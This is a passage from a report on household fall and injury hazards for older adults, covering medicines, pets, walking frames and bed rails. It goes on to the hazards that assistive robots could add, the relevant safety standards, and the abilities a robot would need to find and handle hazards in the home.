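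A plausible explanation is that a doctor had raised the dose because the medicine did not seem to be working, without knowing that the patient often forgot to take it. Taking every tablet would then be an overdose. The trial was preparation for a larger one, so its warning is tentative. But if it is right, a robot that reminds someone to take every tablet could do the same harm, so a doctor or pharmacist should review the prescriptions before the reminders start.

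Organisers also leave out some of the riskiest medicines. In the British trial, pharmacists kept warfarin, a blood thinner, in its own packaging because its dose can change at short notice. Yet blood thinners account for about one in five emergency visits for harm from medicines, according to the CDC.

### Choking, carbon monoxide and indoor temperature

Choking happens when food or another object blocks the airway. Stroke, Parkinson's disease and dementia can all weaken swallowing, and loose dentures make it harder to chew. The usual precautions are softer food, smaller mouthfuls and sitting upright to eat. People who are choking often cannot speak, so a device that relies on a spoken call for help would not work for them.

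Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns without enough air, for instance in a faulty boiler or a fireplace with a blocked chimney. It replaces oxygen in the blood and has no colour or smell. Early symptoms include headache, dizziness and confusion, which a visitor could easily mistake for flu or, in someone with dementia, for a bad day. Servicing the appliance deals with the source. An alarm can detect the gas, but the resident still has to understand the sound and get outside.

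Older people also cope less well with heat and cold because they sweat and shiver less effectively. Many do not feel thirsty until they are already dehydrated, and water tablets for blood pressure or heart failure add to fluid loss. Someone with dementia may wear a thick cardigan in a heatwave or turn the heating off in January. A thermometer in the room gives a better warning than the resident's sense of comfort, but the right response depends on the home. For example, an old electric heater beside the bed could warm a cold room but also set fire to the blankets. Heating was the most probable cause of fatal fires in North Carolina in early 2026, according to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal.

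## Which hazards are hard to anticipate?

A therapist on a home visit usually sees the home for an hour or two, in daylight and by appointment. Most of the hazard-removal trials in Cochrane's review relied on a single visit, according to Chapman (2023), who summarised the review for Cochrane UK. An inspection like this can miss a hazard for three reasons:

| Why an inspection misses it | Examples | What would help |
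|---|---|---|
| The danger is not visible | A bed rail that can trap someone against the mattress; a walking frame that cannot turn with its wheels on the floor | Testing the equipment or looking up the model |
| The hazard is not there yet | A wet floor; a cat underfoot; weight loss that makes a bed rail unsafe | Being there at the right moment, or coming back |
| The danger depends on what the person will do | Holding on to furniture; climbing on a stool; getting up in the dark | Watching the person and asking about habits |

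This is a working division, not an established one, and some hazards belong in more than one row.

Therapists find it hard to predict even which people will fall. *What are the common areas of risk and their characteristics*, a review of research on occupational therapy in intermediate care, describes a study in which therapists could predict falls to some extent, but no better than a rule based only on whether the person had fallen before and whether they had a neurological condition. Prompts helped therapists recognise a history of falls, but not old age, as a risk factor.

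*Understanding Barriers to Home Safety Assessment Adoption in Older Adults* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 28 people, including six therapists and four geriatricians, to study why so few older people have an assessment. It does not show which hazards therapists overlook. The evidence on missed hazards comes mostly from injury records, sensors, and people's own accounts of how they get around.

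### Hazards that come and go

An in-person assessment can miss hazards that the family tidies away beforehand. Hasegawa and colleagues assessed the home of a Japanese woman with Alzheimer's disease both in person and by video, and they mention that her family tidied the rooms before visits. The family felt the video call needed less preparation, so a remote check may show a home closer to its everyday state.

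A wet floor may be dry again before anyone inspects it. *Prevalence of household falls in long-lived adults and association with extrinsic factors* reports a survey of 350 Brazilians with an average age of 84, of whom 164 had fallen in the past year. Slipping was the main cause (45%), and the bathroom was the most common place (26%). The slipping figure does not separate wet floors from worn mats or loose slippers, so it is only an upper limit on the share of falls caused by water.

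A home visit can easily miss a brief hazard. Suppose a resident showers once a day, at no fixed time within a 14-hour day, and the bathroom floor stays wet for half an hour afterward. A two-hour visit would overlap with the wet period about 18% of the time ((0.5 + 2) / 14 ≈ 0.18). A second visit six months later would raise the chance of seeing the wet floor at least once to only about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that return visits are much better at finding lasting changes than brief ones. A therapist can do better by asking when the floor gets wet.

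Pets are harder to anticipate because they move. CDC's *Nonfatal Fall-Related Injuries Associated with Dogs and Cats* estimates that falls involving these pets sent 86,629 people of all ages to American emergency departments a year between 2001 and 2006. Their injuries made up about 1% of all fall injuries treated there, and dogs were involved in 88% of the pet-related falls.

Based on the CDC's separate figures for dogs and cats, the person tripped or fell over the animal in roughly 35% of the cases. In about a fifth of the dog-related falls, the dog pushed or pulled the person, and another 9% involved a toy, food bowl or other pet item. An inspector could notice a food bowl in the hallway but couldn't predict where the dog will lie down that night.

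Older people have more pet-related injuries than younger adults. *The Benefit of Pets and Animal-Assisted Therapy* reports about 70 a year per 100,000 people aged 65 and over, compared with 29 per 100,000 people aged 35 to 44. It also describes 16 fractures among older Australians, who commonly tripped over an animal, which in some cases was a goat or a donkey, or fell while bending down to feed it.

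Falls caused by dogs can injure older adults severely. Burns, Mannino and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes in the Older Appalachian Trauma Population After Falls Caused by Dogs*, studied 94 patients at an American trauma centre. Of the 64 who were 65 or over, 38 had broken a hip or pelvis, compared with 3 of the 30 younger patients. Trauma centres see the worst cases, so most dog-related falls are probably less serious. Half of the falls in the study happened while the person was walking or jogging with the dog, and 57% happened outdoors, so making the inside of the home safer would not have prevented many of them. By contrast, the CDC found that 62% of dog-related falls happened in or around the home, although its figure included the area just outside the home, and Burns and colleagues classed porches as outdoors.

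People also adapt to their pets. Chapman's grandmother had a cat that wound around her ankles, so she shuffled to nudge it ahead of her. Someone who inspected the home while she was sitting down might note the cat but would not see the shuffle.

### Habits that show only in movement

Many people with poor balance cross a room by moving from one support to the next, which clinicians call furniture walking. In *I can manage the challenge*, a study of people with balance problems after a first stroke, a 79-year-old man described going from a chair to a door post and then to a railing. Many participants used walls and furniture this way, and several needed more support when the light was poor. Someone who inspected the room without him would see the chair as ordinary furniture.

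People who hold on to furniture or walking aids for support can lose that support when they carry something. In *Fall-Related Activity Avoidance among Persons with Late Effects of Polio*, participants said they leaned on furniture, handles or walking aids indoors. They found walking with a tray so difficult that they often avoided it, and they said even a small unevenness in a carpet could be very risky. A therapist who watches such a person cross a room empty-handed would therefore not learn how safely they can carry a meal to the table.

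Furniture walking also depends on supports that stay in place. Shishov and colleagues analysed care-home footage and found that most of the supports that failed were chairs or walking frames. Tables and counters accounted for only six falls, and a wall and a handrail for one each. Fixed supports may well be safer, but the researchers counted only falls, not the times residents held each support safely, so their counts don't measure how much safer.

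Climbing on a stool and walking in the dark are also easy to miss. Both were common among the Brazilians in Ferreira and colleagues' self-report study. A therapist would have to ask about them, since few people are likely to climb on a stool during a safety visit.

How people judge their own abilities may matter as well. *A population study on factors associated with unintentional falls* covered 653 older Iranians and classified their behaviour from observations of how they moved and carried out daily activities:

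| Observed behaviour | People | Fell in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of their current abilities | 514 | 35% |
| Took risks | 103 | 49% |
| Underestimated their abilities | 31 | 77% |
| Overestimated their abilities | 5 | 4 of the 5 |

Participants reported falls from the past year, and a fall can destroy someone's confidence, so the high figure for people who underestimated themselves probably does not mean that caution is dangerous. This objection applies less to the figure for risk-takers, since a fall would probably make people more careful, but that figure is still not proof that taking risks caused the falls.

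### Changes in the person

A home can also become dangerous when nothing in it changes. The woman Hasegawa and colleagues assessed had been falling a few times a year before she broke a bone near her knee in a fall and spent a month in hospital. After she came home, she fell about once a month for two years. When care workers from her day centre collected her, they looked briefly around the house and asked about any difficulties, but nobody carried out a specialist assessment until her family asked for help.

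She scored 50 out of 56 on the Berg Balance Scale, where a score of 45 or lower indicates a risk of frequent falls, so the test would not have identified her as at risk. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that poor attention and a low awareness of risk partly explain why she fell despite her good score. She did not change her habits after the fracture. She also sometimes forgot that she had fallen, so asking only her about past falls could have produced the wrong answer.

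After the assessments, the family made several changes, including handrails, better lighting and safer slippers, and she had no falls for at least five months. If her falls had continued at random at one a month, a gap that long would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement was probably real. But with one person and several changes at once, it is impossible to tell which change helped, or whether her family was watching her more closely.

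Medicines can change a person's risk without leaving any visible sign in the home. Wilson and colleagues advise physiotherapists to review a client's medicines, and their screening questions cover whether the client regularly takes more than four medicines, more than nine, or any that affect the mind, such as sleeping pills and antidepressants. Counting medicines is not very informative in very old people, since 80% of the Brazilians in the household falls survey took four or more. A count also would not show that someone had started a new medicine last week or had taken this morning's tablets twice. A double dose can cause drowsiness or low blood pressure, which would make a familiar staircase harder to climb.

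### Walking frames

Doctors and therapists provide walking frames to prevent falls, yet people who use walking aids fall more often than people who don't. *Factors Influencing the Use of Walking Aids by Frail Elderly People* cites research in which users had 2.6 times the risk of falling (interval 1.2 to 4.6). Poor balance probably explains much of the difference, as in the Iranian study of home hazards, but the way people use their aids may also contribute.

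Thies, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Are older people putting themselves at risk when using their walking frames?*, studied walking frame use where people lived. They gave 17 older people, most of them in care homes, frames with force sensors in the feet and put pressure-sensing insoles in their shoes. They then filmed the participants walking ordinary household routes, such as from the lounge to the kitchen.

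The correct way to use a walking frame depends on its type. Someone with a pick-up frame, which has no wheels, should lift it forward while standing on both feet and step only once the frame is back on the floor. Someone with a front-wheeled frame should push it, keeping the front wheels on the floor. All 16 people who tried the front-wheeled frame at home lifted the wheels at times. They lifted them in an average of 16% of the periods when they had one foot on the floor and about 30% of the periods when they had both feet on the floor.

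In the films, rooms were cramped and cluttered, and users had to get over carpet edges and turn in tight spaces. The walking frames' front wheels could not swivel, so turning with the wheels on the floor seemed impossible. Some people picked the frame up and carried it round the corner, which left them without support while they turned. Others spun it on one leg, and its other legs nearly hit their feet. The leaflets supplied with frames generally do not explain how to turn. "Incorrect use" therefore seems partly due to the frame and the instructions, rather than carelessness.

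Thies and colleagues tested ten of the participants in a laboratory and a furnished test flat to find out whether this made people less stable. They treated the person and the frame as one object with several feet on the floor. The stability margin is the distance from the point where their combined weight presses on the floor to the nearest edge of the area enclosed by those feet. If the margin shrinks to zero, the person and frame start to tip over.

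Incorrect use reduced the average stability margin by 12% to 25% for front-wheeled walking frames and by 37% to 49% for pick-up frames, though only three people used a pick-up frame. The researchers did not record falls, so they could not show how many falls this loss of stability causes. In care-home footage that Shishov and colleagues studied, about 6% of falls involved tripping over a walking frame or losing its support.

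An older adult may be using a walking frame without anyone having checked that it suits them. Five users in a discussion group had obtained their walking aids from hospitals, nurses and social services, but also from charity shops, online retailers, relatives and a raffle. Thies and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 80% of people with wheeled frames had received no guidance on using them. Ten health professionals told them that they train people to use a frame through practice and repetition, which could also make bad habits permanent.

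### Bed rails

A portable bed rail is a frame that people attach to an ordinary bed to avoid falling out, or to help them turn over or get up. In its *Safety Standard for Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 310 deaths linked to these rails from 2003 to 2021. In 284 of them, the person became trapped, usually with the torso between the rail and the mattress and the neck resting on the lower bar. Only 23 deaths involved a fall. About half of the people died at home, and 246 were aged 70 or over.

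At least 73 of those who died had dementia or another mental condition, and 17 had Parkinson's disease. The records gave no medical condition for 123 others. Estimating how much each condition adds to the danger would also require knowing how many users have it.

Bed rail deaths are rare, at about 16 a year, whereas falls kill tens of thousands of older Americans. The bed rail count is probably too low for 2020 and 2021, because death certificates can take two to three years to reach the CPSC. The figures also don't show how many falls the rails prevent. But a visitor may take a rail as a sign that someone has already dealt with the risk, and it is hard to tell from an empty, neatly made bed where a sleeping person might slide.

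A safe bed rail can become unsafe. The *National Patient Safety Alert* (2023) from the MHRA, the British regulator, covers 18 deaths and 54 serious injuries over five years involving medical beds, trolleys, rails, grab handles and turning devices. Some people became trapped after their condition or equipment changed and nobody updated the risk assessment. The MHRA warns that small people can get caught in narrower gaps, and recommends special beds for adults who are under 146 cm tall, weigh less than 40 kg or have a very low body mass index. Someone who loses a lot of weight could therefore be at risk from a rail that was safe when a therapist checked it. A new pressure-relieving mattress can also be dangerous if it does not fit the rail properly.

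Sometimes a product's name is the only sign that it is hazardous, as with some adult portable bed rails. CPSC staff found no rail on the market that complied with the industry's 2017 voluntary standard, and the Commission made a modified version compulsory in 2023. Unsafe rails have still reached homes since then. CPSC's *Vive Health Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2026) covers about 122,000 rails sold between 2019 and 2025, after the deaths of a 93-year-old man at home and a 97-year-old man in an assisted living facility. CPSC's *Xentrawave Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2026), published in November, followed the death of an 89-year-old woman. Xentrawave had sold its rails on Amazon for about $40 until August 2026.

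Checking a rail against the recall list would find only some of these products. The Vive Health notice warns that the company's rails may have no model number or brand label. An assessor who could not identify the rail would have to look for a receipt, ask who bought it or test the gap.

### Changes that take away a support

Bed rails are the best-documented example of a safety measure that can cause harm. Clearing a room could also cause harm if it removes something the resident relies on. For example, the man who walked from a chair to a door post to a railing would have a gap in his route if someone moved the chair to widen the path. This is an inference from his description of getting around, not a recorded accident.

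The Japanese case shows how much a judgement about one object can depend on another. The two therapists had disagreed about the raised door thresholds and the floor cushion, but after discussion they decided that the risk was low because the woman always held on to doors and tables as she passed. If her family later moved a table, that reasoning would no longer apply.

Hasegawa and colleagues also suggest that the thresholds and the cushion may never have been dangerous, because she did not fall even though the family received only warnings about them. But their results table lists a ramp for the thresholds and the removal of the cushion. If the family made those changes, the lack of falls does not show that the original objects were harmless.

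Changing a familiar layout may be risky too, especially in the dark. One of the three older people Lee and colleagues interviewed compared their knowledge of the home to knowing a childhood home, and could avoid small obstacles even when getting up at night. If someone moves a table without telling the resident, part of that knowledge is no longer correct.

An emptier floor does not always make people steadier. In the walking-frame study, participants' stability margins were smaller in the clear laboratory than in the furnished flat, by 24% when they had one foot on the floor. Thies and colleagues suspect that the tape marking the route in the laboratory distracted people, so the result is weak evidence against clearing rooms. But it suggests that a therapist who changes a room should then watch the person use it.

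Researchers do not know how often changes to the home injure people. Chapman reports that the Cochrane reviewers asked researchers to record any harms from these changes in future trials. The pooled reduction in falls already accounts for falls that the changes caused, as long as participants reported them. But a few people could have become worse off even though falls decreased on average.

### How therapists look for these hazards

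Watching a person do a task is the most direct way to find dangers that depend on movement. It would show furniture walking, or a person carrying their walking frame round corners. A patient who uses a frame safely in a wide hospital corridor can still struggle in a narrow hallway at home. The health professionals in the walking-frame study agreed that home assessments are important, but only intermediate care teams offered them.

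People may behave differently when someone is watching, so therapists also ask questions. Cockayne and colleagues planned to open OTIS visits by asking, among other things, what the person already does to avoid falling. The answer could show which furniture the person holds on to while walking, before anyone moves it. The plan does not list near misses, such as grabbing a door frame after a stumble, but asking about them could reveal a hazard before it injures someone.

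Comparing a resident's answers with a professional's can also help identify hazards. *Efficacy of a multiple-component and multifactorial personalized fall prevention program* tested a programme for people with stroke, Parkinson's disease or frailty. Participants completed a questionnaire about risks in their homes, and a physiotherapist then filled in the same questionnaire during a 60-to-90-minute visit and compared the answers. Differences might point to night-time problems that the physiotherapist could not see or risks that the resident no longer noticed. The physiotherapist returned three more times to supervise exercises and checked whether the participant had followed the earlier advice.

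HARP went further by making the search for new hazards an explicit purpose of its six-month visit. Stark and colleagues report that 93% of the people who completed the first part of the programme also had this visit, so most people who have agreed to one inspection will accept a second. The count of hazards at that visit combines unfixed old hazards with new ones, so it does not show how quickly new hazards appear. Recording the two separately would help services decide how often to return.

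HARP also excluded people whose score on a memory test suggested dementia. These people may need return visits more than most, because their abilities decline and they may not remember or report a fall. A therapist who relied on HARP to choose a six-month interval for someone like the Japanese woman would be guessing. She had been falling about once a month, so she could have fallen about six more times before the therapist came back.

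## What new hazards does a robot bring into the home?

A robot can hurt an older person by getting underfoot, toppling over, startling or hurrying them, spilling something hot, or giving way when they lean on it. Few such injuries have been recorded, so most of the risks in this section are inferred from how older people already get hurt and from what residents and care staff expect of robots.

### Recorded injuries and recalls

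The clearest report of a robot vacuum injuring someone dates from February 2015, when a vacuum in South Korea caught the hair of a 52-year-old woman napping on the floor and kept running for more than a minute. Firefighters freed her, and she lost only a few strands of hair, according to The Robot Report.

Several robotic pool cleaners have been recalled in the United States because their batteries overheat. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* lists 10 reports of overheating or fire and no injuries. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 19 reports of melting, smoke or fire and no injuries. RecallCheck's *Aiper Elite Pro GS100 cordless robotic pool vacuum cleaners* lists 17 reports and one minor burn to a fingertip. Pool cleaners work outdoors or in a pool room, but a home assistive robot charges in the house,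 perhaps while its owner is asleep.

None of these reports describes an older person tripping over a robot. That is weak evidence that such falls are rare, because injury records may not mention the robot. RecallCheck's *Aspen Pointe*, a copy of an American workplace record, describes an employee who got tangled in a vacuum cleaner's cord and broke a hip. Its coded fields list the floor as the source of the injury and a cord as the secondary source, and only the written description mentions vacuuming. If hospitals code falls over robot vacuums similarly, a search by product would miss them.

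Humanoids have also had few chances to injure anyone at home. Rachman and colleagues put worldwide shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, and many of those go to factories and laboratories.

### Getting underfoot

A robot vacuum is low and moves around, so people could trip over it as they do over cats and dogs. A household can reduce this risk by scheduling the vacuum to run while the resident is out or sitting down.

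Designers have tried to make such robots easier to notice. *Floor Cleaners as Helper Pets* describes work with two care homes in Odense, Denmark, on a robot vacuum for people with late-stage dementia. The researchers made it look like an orange striped cat and gave it predictable movements. Most residents tried to play with it, and the researchers saw no fright or accidents. Other residents ignored it, sometimes because it was outside their field of view, and the researchers concluded that these residents might trip over it. Bending down to the floor to play with it could also be risky for someone with poor balance.

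A parked robot takes up space too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise care homes to place docking stations and cables where they do not obstruct movement. They add that evacuation rules limit where a larger robot can wait or turn. Private homes seldom have such rules, and the only free socket may be in a narrow hallway.

### Startling and hurrying people

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people at a nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a planned robot that would fetch residents and guide them to therapy. All the groups feared that a resident would fall on the way, either because of a sudden change in fitness or after stumbling over or bumping into something. The robot was not yet doing this job, so their answers show only what they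 expected.

The residents did not mind a robot overtaking them in the hallway if it passed on their left, adjusted its speed and gave a signal. Zhong and Schmiedel argue that any fright could endanger people this vulnerable. Merck Manuals' *Falls in Older Adults* supports part of that argument, explaining that age-related changes in how muscles work can make it harder to regain balance after a bump.

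A guide robot can also hurry someone without touching them. Participants wanted the robot to match each resident's walking speed, but it was meant to get residents to therapy on time. If its software prioritized punctuality, a slow walker might rush to keep up. Spoken reminders could also make someone get up too quickly to answer them.

### Robots that fall over

A two-legged robot needs continuous control to balance, so it may fall if its power fails, while a robot with a wide, wheeled base usually stays upright. This complicates the emergency stop, a standard safety measure for machines. An emergency stop can make a factory arm safe by cutting its power, but it can make a standing humanoid fall on whoever is beside it.

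One solution is for the robot to lower itself before a person reaches it. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. That may suit a warehouse where people seldom come close. In a small flat, the resident is nearly always close, so the robot would get little done, and the resident could trip over it when it kneels in a hallway.

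### Leaning on a robot

Caregivers and therapists at the nursing home let residents lean on them during walks. According to Zhong and Schmiedel, participants wanted a robot sturdy enough to lean on too. One therapist explained that residents often stop and say they feel dizzy, and that the robot must then be able to support them.

Many robots could not. Suppose a robot weighs 25 kg, or about 245 newtons, and its centre of gravity is 15 cm from the edge of its base. Someone then pushes it sideways at a height of 90 cm. The robot starts to tip when the push times its height exceeds the robot's weight times the distance to the edge:

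F × 0.90 > 245 × 0.15, so F > 41 newtons

In an example with invented numbers, the force needed to tip a robot is about the force needed to hold up four kilograms, and a person losing their balance can easily push harder. The same calculation applies to any rigid robot on a level floor. An outstretched arm carrying a load makes the robot easier to tip towards that side, because it moves the centre of gravity towards the edge of the base. If the wheels turn freely, the robot may roll away before it tips.

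People who steady themselves on furniture may reach for a robot without thinking about whether it can hold them. A warning in the manual would do little to stop that.

Some robots are built to bear a person's weight. Humanoid Liability's *Eldercare robotics liability* describes one called E-BAR, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in May 2025. It follows a person, supports them as they walk, sit and stand, and inflates airbags to catch them if they fall. But devices designed for support can fail. *Safety Concerns in Mobility-Assistive Products for Older Adults*, an analysis of online reviews, includes a reviewer whose grandmother fractured her pelvis when she accidentally pressed the triggers that fold her walking frame. Such reviews describe how aids fail, but they don't measure how often this happens.

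### Handing things over and moving them

*Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, lists fetching drinks and plates of food among the tasks for personal care robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes several ways a robot's commands can be unsafe. The table illustrates them with hypothetical examples involving a mug of hot tea.

| Problem with the command | What could happen with the tea |
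|---|---|
| Omitted | The gripper does not open, and the resident tugs at the mug |
| Issued when it is unsafe | The arm offers a full mug to someone with shaking hands |
| Too early or in the wrong order | The gripper opens before the resident has a firm hold |
| Wrong duration | The arm keeps moving forward after the mug reaches the resident's hand |

In all four cases, the robot could scald someone even while staying within strict limits on speed and force. Handing over a heavy object could also cause a fall. Taking a full saucepan at arm's length shifts a person's weight forward, and incorrect weight shifting was the most common cause of falls in the Canadian care-home footage.

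A tidying robot can cause harm after it leaves the room if it has moved a walking frame or chair that the resident relies on. Outdated information makes this more likely. *Physical AI* counts a "stale" estimate of the robot's surroundings as an operational hazard. For example, a robot might return a walking frame to the left of the bed, where it stood last week, although the resident now gets out on the right. This is also an inference and is not based on a documented injury.

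### Could a helpful robot make someone weaker?

A robot that does every chore gives its owner less reason to move. Merck Manuals describes muscle weakness of any type as a major predictor of falls, and researchers consider exercise the best-supported way to prevent them. If carrying laundry and reaching into cupboards help someone keep their strength, giving up these tasks could lead to a fall months or years later. In the competence-press model, a home can also demand too little of its resident.

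Zhong and Schmiedel similarly suggest that nursing home residents who rely on a robot for simple tasks, such as turning on a light, could lose mental stimulation and some of their autonomy. They offer no data for this, and their example has little to do with muscles.

Handing chores to a robot may not reduce people's strength much. Light housework may do less for strength or balance than a deliberate exercise programme, and a robot can also encourage activity. Brian Marquis's Stretch 4, for example, plays him a workout video. Neither point shows how people's strength changes when a robot takes over their chores. Measuring that would require following similar households with and without a robot.

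The strongest reply to concerns about these hazards is that chores injure people too. In RecallCheck's *FirstService Residential, LLC*, another workplace record, a man tripped over his own feet while vacuuming and broke his hip. He was an employee, not an older resident, so the case shows only that housework can cause a serious fall. Climbing on a stool to reach kitchen utensils is probably more dangerous than vacuuming.

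Whether a robot's help is worth the lost exercise depends on the chore. If a robot halves the number of risky moments in someone's week, their chance of falling at each one would have to more than double before they fell more often overall. Climbing on a stool is dangerous and provides little exercise, whereas fetching cups of tea involves many short walks that may be fairly safe. A robot that took over only the climbing would probably be better for a person who can still walk to the kitchen, while someone who gets dizzy on the way might need it to fetch the tea too.

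Residents in the nursing-home study wanted to decide whether the robot should only remind them of therapy or also walk with them. But one caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger of walking back alone, and would put safety first for them.

### What ISO 13482 requires

The main safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. According to BSI, the standard requires manufacturers to assess the risks of each model, keep it stable while it moves and carries loads, set maximum speeds for its tasks, and ensure it can stop safely when it senses an obstacle. The standard is voluntary, though a court could use it as a benchmark after an accident.

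ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision. It suggested that future editions might include more data on particular groups, such as elderly people. Such data matter because a bump that only bruises a younger adult could knock over a frail person.

The standard applies to a robot's intended use and to other conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Leaning on the robot is probably foreseeable, since care staff raised it before the guide robot was in service. A manufacturer could make the robot stronger, or might only add a warning.

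ISO marked the first edition of the standard for revision in July 2021, and its members voted on a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. The draft drops robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. It excludes cleaning robots that fall under other standards, so it still does not cover many robot vacuums.

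ISO registered the final draft of the new edition for formal approval in July 2025, but the standard's catalogue entry still listed the 2014 edition as the published version in August 2026.

### Standards for humanoids

ISO is also writing a standard for robots that must actively balance, including two-legged and four-legged ones. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026, at an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

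The draft standard does not cover household robots. It applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere. A humanoid in a private home would therefore still fall under ISO 13482, the general standard for service robots, after the new standard is published.

A study group at the engineering association IEEE spent 18 months on a report about humanoid robots among the public more broadly, published in September 2025. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather) describes the report as a roadmap for later standards and says it calls for new ways to test stability and how robots behave when they fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

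Two other projects on robots set no limits on physical harm. A European standard from January 2026, EN IEC 62849, provides performance tests for household robots, including tests of obstacle avoidance, but no safety requirements, according to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026). In June 2026, IEEE (2026) approved a project on safety and trust in human-robot relationships, which addresses problems such as inappropriate attachment.

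### Limits on the robot or an understanding of hazards?

None of these standards appears to require a robot to recognise household hazards in general. ISO 13482 comes closest by requiring manufacturers to reduce the chance of incorrect autonomous decisions and the resulting harm. BSI gives the example of a robot that carries people, which should check that its passenger is properly seated before it sets off. That check requires some understanding of the situation, but it covers only one danger that the designers identified in advance.

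Most of the standard concerns the machine. In the 2024 draft, the clause on robot motion takes up about eight pages, and the clause on autonomous decisions takes up about one. The draft's definitions also focus on the robot. It defines a "hazardous surface condition" as one that creates an unacceptable risk for a mobile robot's travel, such as a surface where the robot could slip or roll over. A wet bathroom floor that a heavy robot can cross safely might not meet that definition, even if a barefoot resident could slip on it.

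Manufacturers have to consider a wider range of hazards in their risk assessments. ISO's application guidelines for the standard include worked examples for high-risk and low-risk servant robots. But manufacturers assess a model before it is sold, so they cannot know whether a particular buyer has a loose rug in the hallway or how well that buyer walks.

Limits on force and speed are still necessary, but a robot can satisfy them without being useful. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot that stays switched off would trivially avoid unsafe behaviour. In a home, even a switched-off robot can be a hazard, because one left in the bathroom doorway is an obstacle at night.

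The standards are less clear about a robot sold to find hazards. *Physical AI* notes that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and the hazards its makers identify. If a robot reports that a hallway is safe and the resident then trips on a rug there, the robot has not collided with anyone or exceeded any limit. The failure could count as an incorrect autonomous decision only if the manufacturer had treated finding rugs as part of the robot's job.

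## What would a robot need to know and do?

On a good home visit, a therapist inspects the rooms, learns how the resident uses them, works out what could go wrong, agrees on changes with the resident and returns later to check. A robot dealing with household hazards would have to do much the same. No safety standard or clinical tool lists the abilities it would need. The six below are original to this report and based on the evidence on home visits and injuries. No known trial has tested a robot with all six.

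| Ability | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice objects and their state | Camera images, light levels, the items on an assessment tool | A list of what is where, including what is missing or hard to check | Misses a wet floor or an absent handrail |
| Know the resident | What the resident and carers say, a therapist's report, observed movement | A short, dated profile of abilities, habits and supports | Takes a good day for a typical one |
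| Foresee how the two will meet | The list, the profile, the task and the time of day | The likeliest and the worst ways to get hurt | Judges each object by itself |
| Choose a response | Those risks, the robot's skills and how sure it is | Fix, ask, warn, leave alone or call a person | Acts when it should ask, or asks about everything |
| Get agreement | A proposed change and the resident's earlier decisions | A yes, a no or a condition | Treats silence, or a relative's yes, as consent |
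| Look again | New images, events and the results of earlier changes | A corrected list and profile | Relies on an old picture of the home or the person |

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and has been unsteady since a stroke, tells her robot at nine in the evening to tidy the hallway between her bedroom and the toilet. The hallway contains a sleeping cat, a walking frame, a wooden chair and a cable that crosses the toilet doorway and powers a night light. When Ruth gets up at night, she walks with the frame as far as the chair and leaves the frame there because it is too wide for the doorway. She then holds the back of the chair while she reaches for the doorpost. At the start, the robot has only her instruction and its camera images.

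### Noticing objects and their state

HOME FAST gives an idea of how much a camera could find alone, though the answers to some of its questions about the physical home depend on the resident. For example, on WIHD's copy of the form, a shower rail passes only if the person can reach it without leaning far enough to lose their balance. The table lists six questions from the form, and the actions in the last column are proposals that aren't part of the tool.

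| HOME FAST question | What a camera can show | What the robot must learn from the person | Proper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are walkways clear? | A cable across a doorway, or furniture that narrows the hall | Whether they hold on to any of it | Move cables if the resident has agreed; ask about furniture |
| Can they get in and out of bed safely? | The height of the bed and what stands beside it | Whether they pull themselves up on the bedside table | Leave the table; suggest a therapist's visit |
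| Can they switch on a light from bed? | A lamp and how far away it is | Whether they use it at night | Offer to bring the lamp closer |
| Is there a sturdy rail by the bath or shower? | A rail, or a towel rail in its place | Whether they can reach it, and what they hold instead | Tell the resident and a person who can fit one |
| Are they wearing well-fitting shoes or slippers? | Bare feet or backless slippers | Whether other shoes hurt | Offer to bring a better pair |
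| Can they look after pets safely? | A bowl on the floor, or a cat in the way | Who fills the bowl, and whether they have to bend | Offer to lift the bowl; leave the cat |

A robot also has to report what is missing from a home. Stark and colleagues report that the hazards therapists dealt with most often in HARP, the St Louis trial of home hazard removal, included a lack of hand support and a lack of adaptive equipment. Software that detects objects such as cables and shoes would not detect a missing rail.

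Most research on robots that find hazards has started with hazards on the floor. *Active fall prevention* (2021) describes a system for a simple robot without an arm that uses a camera to detect and classify dangerous objects, such as a newspaper blown off a table. The robot then raises an alarm or interrupts its current task. All four objects in Ruth's hallway are on the floor, but only one of them should be moved.

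A useful list for that hallway would record that the cable is plugged in, the cat is asleep, the frame is upright and the chair has no wheels. Wheels matter because Merck Manuals' *Home Assessment Checklist for Hazards That Increase Risk of Falling* advises against chairs that roll or swivel. The list should also mark what the robot could not check. A loose chair leg, for example, may look sound in a picture.

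### Knowing the resident

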